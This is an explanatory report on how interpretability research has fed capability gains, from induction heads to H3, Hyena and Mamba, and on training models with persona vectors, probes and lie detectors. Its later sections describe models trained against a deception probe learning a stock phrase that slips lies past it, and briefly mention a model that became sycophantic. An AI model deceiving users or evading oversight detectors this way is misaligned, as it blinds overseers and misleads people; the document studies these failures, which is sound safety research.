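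Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the team also intervened. In one experiment they altered the architecture. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that other tokens search when they decide where to attend. The team blended each key *k*ⱼ with the key of the token before it:

*k*ⱼ′ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

where the model learns the mixing weight *s*, between 0 and 1. This does the first head's job, so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with the change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than before. In another experiment, the team removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

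The team had no such removals for its largest models and called the evidence there correlational. Perhaps the models learn at that moment how to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from models somewhat larger than those used in the removals. When its researchers switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a 3-billion-parameter model got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were artificial, the result doesn't settle how much of a large model's in-context learning on ordinary text comes from induction heads.

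Designers of new architectures didn't need to wait for that to be settled. The paper gave them reason to think that much of what makes language models useful depended on a very simple skill, which they could test on a tiny network.

### How H3 turned the finding into a test

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. In its basic form,

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ
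*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

where *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the summary and *y*ᵢ is the output. The matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D** are learned in training and are the same at every step. Attention goes back to every earlier token, but a state space model has only its summary to consult, which makes it cheap on long inputs. By 2022 these models did very well on audio and time series but lagged behind transformers on text. Fu and colleagues asked whether they lacked some ability that attention has, or whether companies had simply put more money and specialised hardware into attention.

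Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks that Olsson and colleagues' work had connected with in-context learning. In the induction head task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1* and then *a*, and has to answer *2*. Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on each task, and models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured the larger models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state space models.

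| Type of layer | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing models lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember a token that came after a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens in different parts of a sequence. The H3 layer supplies both. It computes three versions of its input, **Q**, **K** and **V**, and combines them as

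**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and each SSM is a state space model. Suppose that *a* is followed by *3* and the layer has to recall the *3* when *a* returns:

1. The shift model keeps a record of the last few tokens, so that when *3* arrives the layer still has *a* available.
2. The first multiplication lets *3* through because the token before it was *a*.
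3. The diagonal model stores *3* for the rest of the sequence.
4. The second multiplication releases *3* only when the current token is *a*.

H3's first step does the same thing as the first attention head in Anthropic's circuit. Fu and colleagues sketched how a two-layer attention model could solve associative recall. They said that Olsson and colleagues' construction had inspired the sketch, and noted that the model's first layer approximates a shift. So interpretability research influenced the choice of tests for H3 and probably some of its design. The multiplications came from linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that takes less compute, which Fu and colleagues said had loosely inspired the layer.

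The test scores didn't exactly track performance on text. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on web text. Still, H3 closed nearly 90% of the perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer.

### What H3 achieved

H3 did best when Fu and colleagues kept some attention. A hybrid with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6 on web text, one point better than the transformer. They then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. On the Pile, a large collection of text, the largest had a perplexity of 5.4, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. It also averaged slightly higher than two comparable transformers on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests.

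These results look less impressive as evidence that the recall tests were useful. A hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid, even though Gated State Spaces had nearly failed the induction head task. Two attention layers can probably do the recalling for the whole network, which leaves H3 less to add. H3 without attention was also much weaker than its perplexity suggested. A pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, while transformers of that size scored about 50% and the H3 hybrid 53.9%.

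Some of the gains had nothing to do with induction heads. State space models had been slow because they made poor use of graphics processors, so Fu and colleagues wrote a faster algorithm, FlashConv, which they called critical for training billion-parameter models. It doubled the speed of an older state space model on a standard benchmark. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That advantage comes from the fixed-size summary that every state space model keeps of the earlier text.

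### What the better scaling is worth

The computation needed to compare all pairs of tokens grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens in the text. The corresponding computation in H3 grows with *n* log *n*. If a text grows from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens, making it 32 times as long, the computation for comparing all pairs increases by a factor of 32², or 1,024. The base-2 logarithm of the length rises only from 10 to 15, so H3's computation increases by a factor of 32 × 1.5, or 48.

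The reduction in compute for a whole model is smaller than this. Every layer also processes each token separately, and in either design this work grows 32 times when the text is 32 times longer. With short texts, it takes up most of the compute, so the choice of design hardly affects the total. A hybrid also keeps some quadratic computation. The largest H3 hybrid had attention in two of its 32 layers, so it did about one-sixteenth of the transformer's quadratic computation at any length, but that computation still grows 1,024 times.

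Poli and colleagues timed Hyena against FlashAttention, a highly optimised version of ordinary attention. Hyena was slower on short texts, matched its speed somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and was 100 times as fast at 64,000 tokens. In 2023, a developer who wanted a model to read whole books would therefore have had a strong reason to look at these designs, but they would have offered little benefit for a chatbot that only answered short questions.

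### Hyena

The Hyena paper explicitly describes what it took from interpretability. It used recall and similar tasks to identify properties of attention that seemed to explain its success, and then introduced a layer that has the same properties but needs less compute. For example, attention can connect any two tokens however far apart they are, and the number of parameters it needs doesn't depend on the length of the text.

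A Hyena layer alternates between a convolution, which mixes earlier tokens into the current one according to their distance, and a multiplication, which selects what to keep based on the text's content. It can repeat these steps any number of times, and H3 is the special case with two rounds. A small network generates the convolution's weights, so the convolution can reach further back without more parameters.

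Poli and colleagues also made the tests harder, using more possible tokens and much longer sequences to measure how soon a design breaks down. Associative recall with ten possible tokens only tests whether a design can recall anything at all. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2% of the time and H3 0.6%. The designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on the Pile, which supports using the tests to choose between designs.

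The improvement was modest on ordinary text. With 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training compute, but a version less than half that size saved almost no compute. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes an acknowledgement from the Hyena paper that the work would not have been possible without, among other things, "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". That line isn't in the acknowledgements of the Hyena paper's April 2023 draft. The paper's main text is better evidence anyway, because it names the interpretability papers and explains how the tests led to the design. One of those papers was OpenAI's work on grokking, so Anthropic wasn't the only source.

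### Mamba

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, dealt with a weakness that H3 and Hyena still had. The basic state space model applies the same matrices to every token, so it can't decide that one token is worth remembering and another isn't. Gu and Dao said that they designed their solution from intuitions about two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads. They made several of the model's parameters depend on the current token. In the simplest case this gives

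*g*ₜ = σ(linear function of *x*ₜ)
*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ)*h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ*x*ₜ

where *x*ₜ is now the current input, *h*ₜ is the summary, and σ squeezes its input into a number between 0 and 1. If *g*ₜ is near 0, the model ignores the token, as it might ignore "um" in a transcript. If it is near 1, the model forgets its old summary and starts again from the current token.

In selective copying, a model has to reproduce certain tokens in order while ignoring filler of varying length between them. Adding selection to an older state space layer raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%, compared with 57.0% for H3 and 30.1% for Hyena. On the induction head task, Gu and Dao trained models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy was still perfect at more than a million tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. No other design remained accurate beyond twice the training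 length, although they could test attention only up to about 16,000 tokens. They also found that H3 and Hyena performed about equally well on this task, contrary to Poli and colleagues' results.

Mamba's results on text were the strongest in the chain. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of common tests. Pythia, a family of public transformers trained on the same data, averaged 59.1% at that size and 61.7% with 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as a transformer of similar size, and its computation grows in direct proportion to the length of the text.

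The Mamba paper acknowledges the influence of interpretability, and Mamba also inherited some of that influence from H3, whose basic block it simplifies. But its main improvement was selection, which Gu and Dao described as a general form of the gates in recurrent networks. The selective copying task didn't come from interpretability either. It is a variation on a copying task from 2016, and other researchers had used it in 2019 under another name.

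The three papers came from a small circle. Tri Dao worked on all of them, and the H3 and Hyena teams thanked Albert Gu for discussions. For the induction heads paper to have an effect, only one group that was already trying to replace attention had to notice something in it, not most capability researchers.

### Later recall tests and hybrid models

*Zoology* (2023), another study of recall in efficient language models, calls this approach "mechanistic design", which means using mechanistic interpretations of networks to design new architectures and learning algorithms. The paper thus credits interpretability as a method, beyond one finding about induction heads.

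By 2024, recall tests had become ordinary tools. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) compares candidate designs on six small tasks, then relates their scores to how well they scale. Three of the tasks test recall within the text, one of them with noise added, and another tests selective copying. A designer who uses such tests benefits from the induction heads work without necessarily having read it. Citations are a poor guide to this influence, because a paper may cite Olsson and colleagues only as background, or may depend on tests their work made popular without mentioning them.

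Companies have since built Mamba layers into much larger models, usually combined with attention. AI21 Labs released one such hybrid, Jamba, in 2024, and IBM used Mamba layers in its Granite 4.0 models in 2025. These are commercial products, so the influence of the induction heads research extends to deployed models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, combines ordinary attention with a form of linear attention. Its connection to interpretability is looser, since linear attention was in use before Anthropic described induction heads.

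The hybrids are consistent with the H3 experiments, in which a few attention layers made up for most of what the less computationally demanding layers lacked. They also show that the success was limited, because H3 and its successors were meant to match attention with less computation, and the designs that companies adopted still use attention for part of the work.

### Chan's judgement

In 2023 a commenter under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, apparently Lawrence Chan, played down the significance of H3. He knew of other capability advances that researchers had credited to interpretability, but none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or had lasted as models grew. He explained this by the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human insight into the problem, and said that most structure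 researchers add to networks stops helping once the networks are big enough.

He thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction, and he didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish. If few advances last, each failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, and a single success could have a very large effect.

Mamba appeared in December of that year, and his claim that no such advance had lasted with scale is now harder to defend. Mamba's advantage held at nearly three billion parameters, and commercial hybrid models use its layers at much larger sizes. It is less clear how much of their performance comes from those layers, since the attention layers contribute too. His other claim, about state-of-the-art models, has held up better. No leading developer has publicly credited its strongest model to this line of work, but these companies reveal little about their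 architectures, so their silence is weak evidence that they don't use it.

Another commenter agreed that interpretability had almost never produced lasting capability gains, but added that it had produced just as few for alignment. The commenter thought that far more papers used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, and that the capabilities papers were better. This is a fair complaint about how people use Chan's judgement, because if interpretability has had little effect on anything, its few capability gains are no reason to think it does more good than harm.

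### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a second case, in which looking inside models led to a more direct improvement. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens available to it, in shares that must add up to one. Sometimes nothing in the text is relevant to what a head does, but its attention still has to go somewhere. Researchers noticed that many heads then put most of it on the first token or first few, even when these carry little meaning, and called such tokens attention sinks.

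The observation solved a practical problem. A model can save memory in a very long conversation by keeping only the most recent tokens, say the last 1,000. But once the first tokens are dropped, the heads lose their sinks, attention spreads to irrelevant tokens, and the model's predictions collapse. If the developer also keeps the first four tokens, the model can continue producing sensible text almost indefinitely with a fixed amount of memory, though it loses access to the middle of the conversation.

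Later designers built the attention sink into the architecture. In gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, each attention head has a learned number that takes up some of the head's total attention, so the head can in effect attend to nothing. The change is small, but a leading company has deployed it in a model, and no one has shown the same for H3.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks", which first used attention sinks to handle long texts, counts as interpretability research by a broad definition because it examined a network's internal workings. But its aim was to make models cheaper to run, and safety researchers couldn't have prevented it by keeping their own results private.

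### Potts's wider claim

Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, thinks such cases are common. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) answers people who say the field hasn't improved AI models. He wrote the essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised.

He gives several examples. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions back to parts of the image, and used it to find a classifier with the best results at the time. Research on induction heads led to better state space models, including H3 and the later BASED. Methods for identifying what causes a model's behaviour helped researchers steer language models more effectively. The discovery of register tokens, extra blank tokens that give a network somewhere to store intermediate results, improved transformers that process images.

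Potts also claims, more ambitiously, that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error as analysis, and names the study of attention sinks as an example. He also uses positional encodings to answer the Bitter Lesson. A transformer needs some way to represent the order of its tokens. Early models gave each position its own code, which worked badly for long texts. Researchers found better schemes by studying transformers and the representations they learn, and these schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that more computing power alone would not have been enough, and that the new schemes got better with scale.

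When someone asked for exceptions to the Bitter Lesson besides attention, the answer under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* included improved positional encodings, residual connections (which let information skip layers) and layer normalisation (which keeps activations within a manageable range). If Potts is right about where positional encodings came from, at least one product of analysis has lasted in the largest models, which is also relevant to Chan's judgement.

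The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability. Potts's definition covers almost any careful study of a network, and it would be surprising if a field that broad had not improved capabilities. Chan also thought interpretability included work by people outside AI safety, but he asked about advances whose inventors credited it. The narrower question is more useful for deciding what to publish. Ordinary machine-learning researchers will keep studying positional encodings whatever safety researchers do, so the issue is how much safety researchers' own findings add.

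Potts chose his examples to defend the field, and a list of successes can't show how often analysis fails to help. A broader survey would be better evidence. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach et al., 2024) examines the impact of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing as a whole. Such a survey has to separate papers that merely mention a finding from papers that would have been different without it. The H3 paper clearly belongs in the second group, but many of the papers that now use a recall test are harder to classify.

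Potts is much less positive about safety. He hopes interpretability will eventually make AI safer but thinks it hasn't come close yet. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions it gave the model, as far as the public knows without needing to find a circuit. His advice to the field includes achieving more concrete improvements to models and diversifying away from AI safety.

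People who favour withholding could cite Potts's view that interpretability often improves models and rarely makes them safer, since such a field is a concern under the principle of differential technological development. He may be somewhat too harsh about safety, given Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though that experiment didn't require a detailed account of the network's circuits.

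### What would have happened without the induction heads work

Much of what went into H3 predates the induction heads paper, including state space models for long sequences, linear attention and the gates of recurrent networks. Associative recall is also older, and *Zoology* traces it to research on memory in the 1960s. Researchers had tested neural networks on versions of the task since at least 2014, and Fu and colleagues credited their version to a 2016 paper. Many groups also wanted a replacement for attention that needed less compute, so they had a strong reason to find out why existing replacements did badly on text.

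Still, it was not obvious which test to use. Researchers often judged designs for long sequences on a benchmark called Long Range Arena, where S4D averaged 85.0% and H3 averaged 84.8%. A team that relied on this benchmark would have had no reason to prefer H3, even though H3 was far better at modelling language. Perplexity on ordinary text showed that S4D was worse than attention, but not why. Associative recall was one of many artificial tasks available, and Olsson and colleagues' work gave designers a reason to believe that this one mattered.

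The finding therefore most plausibly brought these designs forward, perhaps by a year or so, though nobody has measured this. As a rough calculation, suppose that a design saves 20% of the compute needed to train a model, about what Hyena saved at its best, and that developers double their training compute every year. The same compute then goes 1.25 times as far, which is equivalent to about four months of growth. If other researchers would have found the design a year later anyway, developers are up to four months ahead during that year. After that, they keep only what they built with the savings, since they would have had the same methods without the finding. Designs that save more on long texts could be more useful to companies whose products depend on processing such texts.

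Withholding the 2022 paper might not have prevented even this. Anthropic's researchers had already described induction heads, and how the two heads in the circuit work together, in an earlier paper. The later paper mainly added evidence that this small circuit matters a great deal in real language models. That evidence justified using recall as a test, but it was also useful for safety. Some safety researchers had feared that in-context learning might be a sign of a hidden optimisation process inside the model with its own goals. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models it came mainly from induction heads, and they saw no evidence of such a process. Anthropic could not have kept the capability insight private without withholding this result too.

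## Interpretability tools used to train and improve models

The designers of H3 took an idea from interpretability and built a new architecture around it. Developers can also apply interpretability tools directly to a model during training, to help choose the training data, change what the model learns from that data, or score the model's answers. Hobbhahn and Chan expected in 2023 that such tools would speed up capability work, and since 2025 several teams have tried to improve models this way.

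### Persona vectors

Anthropic's researchers introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a plain description of the trait to compute one. An automatic procedure collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's:

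*v* = mean(*a* with the trait) − mean(*a* without it)

Activation addition did much the same with a single pair of prompts. Averaging over many answers removes most of what is specific to any one answer.

The vector can help a developer choose training data. Suppose a company wants to train its model on 100,000 customer-service conversations but fears that they will teach it to flatter. For each conversation it records the activations for the answer in the data and for the answer the model would have given by itself, and computes

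*s* = (*a*_data − *a*_model) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

A high *s* means the answer in the data is more flattering than the model's own, so training on it will probably push the model toward flattery. The company can leave out the conversations with the highest scores. Anthropic's researchers found that such scores predicted how a model's character would change and caught some examples that a language model reading the text had missed. Having a language model read the data is simpler, though, and catches the obvious cases.

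Developers can also add *αv* to the activations, where a negative *α* suppresses the trait and a positive one strengthens it. Suppressing a trait in a finished model can make the model worse at other things, so Anthropic's researchers also tried adding the unwanted trait during training. Suppose the training data would pull a model three units along the flattery vector. If the developer adds those three units, the model already gives the flattering answers in the data, so training changes its parameters little in that direction. The developer stops adding the vector before release, which removes most of the flattery.

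The researchers tested steering during and after training on small open models that they trained on data designed to make the models malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Steering during training limited the change in character and lowered scores on a general knowledge test less than steering afterwards did. It improved safety and reliability, and at best preserved general capability. If the developer can identify the bad examples, it is simpler to leave them out. Steering is more useful when the same examples also teach something the developer wants.

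Control over a model's character has commercial uses too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work in which researchers computed ten vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, and combined them to adjust several traits at once. A company that sells customised assistants might want this as much as a safety team does. People have also used interpretability findings to weaken AI models' safeguards.

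### Choosing what a model learns from each example

A training example usually teaches more than its author intended. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

The company uses a sparse autoencoder to see this coming. Training works from a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the network would affect its error on the text. For each feature *k*, Goodfire computes

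*c*ₖ = average over tokens of *f*ₖ (*d*ₖ · *g*)

where *f*ₖ is how active the feature is at a token, *d*ₖ is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient at that token. The features with the largest scores are the ones that the text would change most. In the pirate example these included arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

Ordinary training makes all these changes together. Goodfire wants a developer to be able to write "stop talking like a pirate" and keep only the arithmetic. Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient doesn't work, because the text still calls for pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire has had more success with methods that don't push against what the data require, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop". (Backpropagation is the calculation that produces gradients.)

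Neel Nanda gives a similar explanation in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. But the model could learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so a developer who blocks the malicious concepts during training only has to make malice the harder way to learn the task. If malice were the only way to do well, the block would have to withstand every workaround that training could produce. Nanda helped test this approach, called concept ablation fine-tuning, and reports that it "seems to somewhat work".

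Goodfire concedes that simpler methods would solve the pirate problem. A developer could write matching solutions with and without pirate speech and train the model to prefer the plain ones. Goodfire argues that its own approach needs no extra data and can treat each example separately. It also expects developers to get much more from the same compute. If that is right, the gains in control and capability can't be separated, because a model that learns only the intended lesson from each example is easier to direct and takes less compute to train.

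### Probes as a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Checking a long factual essay takes much more work, because the checker has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to do this checking with little computation. The experiment is Goodfire's main demonstration so far of interpretability in training.

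They trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, to make fewer false claims:

1. Gemma answered questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with access to web search, marked each factual claim as supported or not.
2. The researchers trained probes to find claims in Gemma's activations and predict Gemini's verdicts. Given one false claim and one supported claim, the probe scored the false one higher 94% of the time.
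3. When the probe flagged a claim, the model being trained had to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training couldn't raise its score by rearranging its own activations. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training accounts for ten of these percentage points, measured when the trained model answers by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which led it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The researchers also attached the monitoring probes to the original Gemma and let it insert its own corrections. This reduced false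 claims by roughly 30%, so about half of the full system's reduction was possible without training the model.

The experiment improved reliability but not general capability. Scores on nine standard tests moved by a point or less, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made about 63 claims per answer, as many as before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less.

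Prasad and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which was to ask Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. They generated 256 possible corrections for each false claim, and choosing the best one with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about the quality of a correction that its grades didn't reflect. Using Gemini as the judge throughout would also be simpler, but the researchers estimate that it would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. This cost comparison doesn't show which reward would have produced the better model.

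Gemini also performed the final evaluation, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes would have learned the same mistake and the evaluation would have missed it. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which makes this less worrying.

The method may matter more for capabilities than the result. An easily computed reward for work that no program can check would let developers use reinforcement learning on many more tasks. The next applications the researchers suggest include making models less sycophantic and making their code less verbose. Of these two, only reducing sycophancy has much to do with safety.

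### The leaked test set

Hobbhahn and Chan use the phrase "leaking the alignment test set" for the danger that developers will train against published deception tests. In machine learning, a test set is a group of examples that researchers hold back from training. A model trained on those examples may score well on them but badly on new ones, so its score is no longer a reliable measure of its ability. Similarly, a lie detector becomes less informative once developers train against it.

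In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 45 of them with no false alarms. If a developer discards those 45, five of the remaining 55 models (9%) are deceptive. If the developer instead trains the 45 against the detector, and 30 become honest while 15 learn to evade it, all 100 models pass and 20 of them are deceptive. Training makes most of the deceptive models honest, but a model that passes is about twice as likely to be deceptive as it would be if the 45 had been discarded, and the detector can't identify the 20 that remain.

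A developer can also train against a detector indirectly. Amodei would use his "brain scan" alongside training, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. This puts less optimization pressure on the scan than using it as a reward, but a company that keeps changing its training until the scan finds no problems is still selecting for models that pass the scan.

### Whether detectors survive

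In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested when training with a lie detector makes a model honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened. The system's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies any incident.

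The detector was a simple probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers simulated people who like a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained models on these preferences with two common algorithms. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the scores that a separate reward model gives them. With DPO, it learns only from the pairs of answers already in the dataset. Three of the trained models gave these results:

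| Training algorithm | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In GRPO, a model writes its own answers during training and can learn which lies the detector misses, so GRPO produced mostly dishonest models once the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. DPO gives a model little chance to explore this way, and models trained with it became dishonest more gradually as the detector got worse.

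The result also depended on how far training let the model drift from its starting point. GRPO maximises

*R* − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

where *R* is the reward and the KL term measures how much the model *π* differs from the original *π*₀. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies and *β* below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies. Larger values of *β* brought the share of lies down towards zero. At the smallest value, the answers all followed one template, which opened with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". The model had found a form of words that got lies past the detector.

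Even then, the detector remained partly useful. The dishonest GRPO model's answers mostly scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, a strong penalty for drift, algorithms that allow little experimentation, and a separate detector not used in training. In their tests, a detector based on sparse autoencoders generally did worse than the plain probe.

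In the Goodfire experiment, by contrast, the probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, and the choices were about equally good whether the probes read the frozen model or the trained one. The results probably differed because the two experiments rewarded different things. Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred lies to the truth, so a model gained by evading the detector. Goodfire's reward did not favour false claims as such, and fixing a mistake was probably easier than finding a phrase that fooled the probe. Prasad and colleagues accept that the probes could become less reliable with more training. The frozen copy does not by itself explain the difference, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and their models fooled it through wording alone.

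Real training is likely to fall between the two, since people often prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one. Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. Larger models tend to be easier to probe, according to Cundy and Gleave, but they may also need fewer examples to learn to get past a detector.

### The debate over training on interpretability

Critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". One commenter under *Goodfire and training on interpretability* wrote that choosing among the parts of a gradient would be safe only if developers could interpret all of them correctly. Because they can't, the commenter argued, the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. Another commenter compared Goodfire's plan to a clever design for a perpetual motion machine.

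Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, offered a qualified defence in the same discussion. He thinks human compassion depends on something similar. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he argues that the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs in its learned model of the world. He adds that compassion doesn't usually wear off with age. He would like to know how to build this into an AI system, but he thinks there are both good and bad ways to connect interpretability to rewards, and that nobody yet has the theory needed to tell them apart.

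Nanda sees no basic reason why developers may train on what a model does but not on what happens inside it, since all training rewards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Some goals may be easier to specify in terms of the model's internals, such as that it should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also doubts that interpretability tools are much use yet for testing models, because he knows of no lie detector that he trusts.

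The main objection to training on a model's activations is that it leaves the developer nothing further to check, whereas a developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its activations. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that a more complex probe may still work if a simple one breaks. Goodfire similarly proposes training with faster tools, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower, more powerful ones. It admits that tools which share assumptions about how networks represent things may fail together.

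Nanda worries more about training against a probe that is repeatedly refitted than against a frozen one. If the probe is frozen, someone can probably fit a new one after training. But if the developer refits it every 100 steps, the model may end up with representations that no probe can read. Nanda also expects refitting to make the training more effective, so a developer who cares mainly about results would have a reason to choose the more dangerous version.

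He also thinks that using these methods purely for capabilities might damage oversight less than using them for safety. Training a model to write tidier code probably won't affect how it represents deception, but training it not to cheat might. People usually assume the opposite, that safety applications are the harmless ones. His argument covers only the damage to detectors, though, and writing tidier code still makes the model more useful.

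Critics also worry that companies will adopt any method that works before checking its side effects. One commenter complained that developers tend to assume a method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise, and expected them to adopt any internal detector that seemed to stop cheating. Nanda thought leading companies would change their training systems only for large gains, because doing so would be such a nuisance, but another participant estimated that adding a probe would take a few days.

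Cundy and Gleave recognised that publishing their paper might alert developers to the advantages of training with lie detectors. They published it anyway because they preferred open discussion of risky methods to discussion inside a few large companies. Developers can also learn from the results when the method backfires, which a company could otherwise discover only by producing a dishonest model.

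### The commercial incentive

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for example, may have a legal duty to explain their decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves, and said Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups. Such competition could bring much more money into the field, but it also gives companies a reason to hide their best methods from rivals, whether or not the methods are dangerous, while using them on their own models.

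Goodfire's business depends on such uses. It describes its mission as building "safe and powerful AI". Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, presents interpretability as basic infrastructure for selecting training data, debugging and customising models. Goodfire has also argued that better tools might have helped OpenAI with the flattering version of ChatGPT, whose testers had sensed before release that something was wrong. In early 2026 the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, mentions a first group of prominent customers.

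LessWrong user themanxloiner asked in *themanxloiner's shortform* whether the investment was a big deal. One commenter called it a mildly big deal, mainly because a company now existed whose whole value lay in measuring misalignment and training against the measurement. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, replied that he would endorse such methods for a leading company's training run only if someone had found a strong solution to the test-set problem, and that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

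McGrath thought the leading AI companies were highly unlikely to become major customers of Goodfire, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and a company that had seen the method could develop its own version. Nanda agreed, and doubted that any of them would pay more than about $25 million for something it could rediscover. Critics replied that one of these companies might buy Goodfire, and that they couldn't see where else Goodfire would get enough profit to justify its valuation. Nanda suggested the profit could come from companies that adapt open-weight models for their own use.

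McGrath would not promise to refuse the leading companies as customers. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which he considers almost certainly harmless. A good alignment method would also be worthless if nobody used it on the models that matter. He could also imagine selling methods that help with alignment and bring a "small but bounded capabilities uplift", and gave reducing hallucinations as an example.

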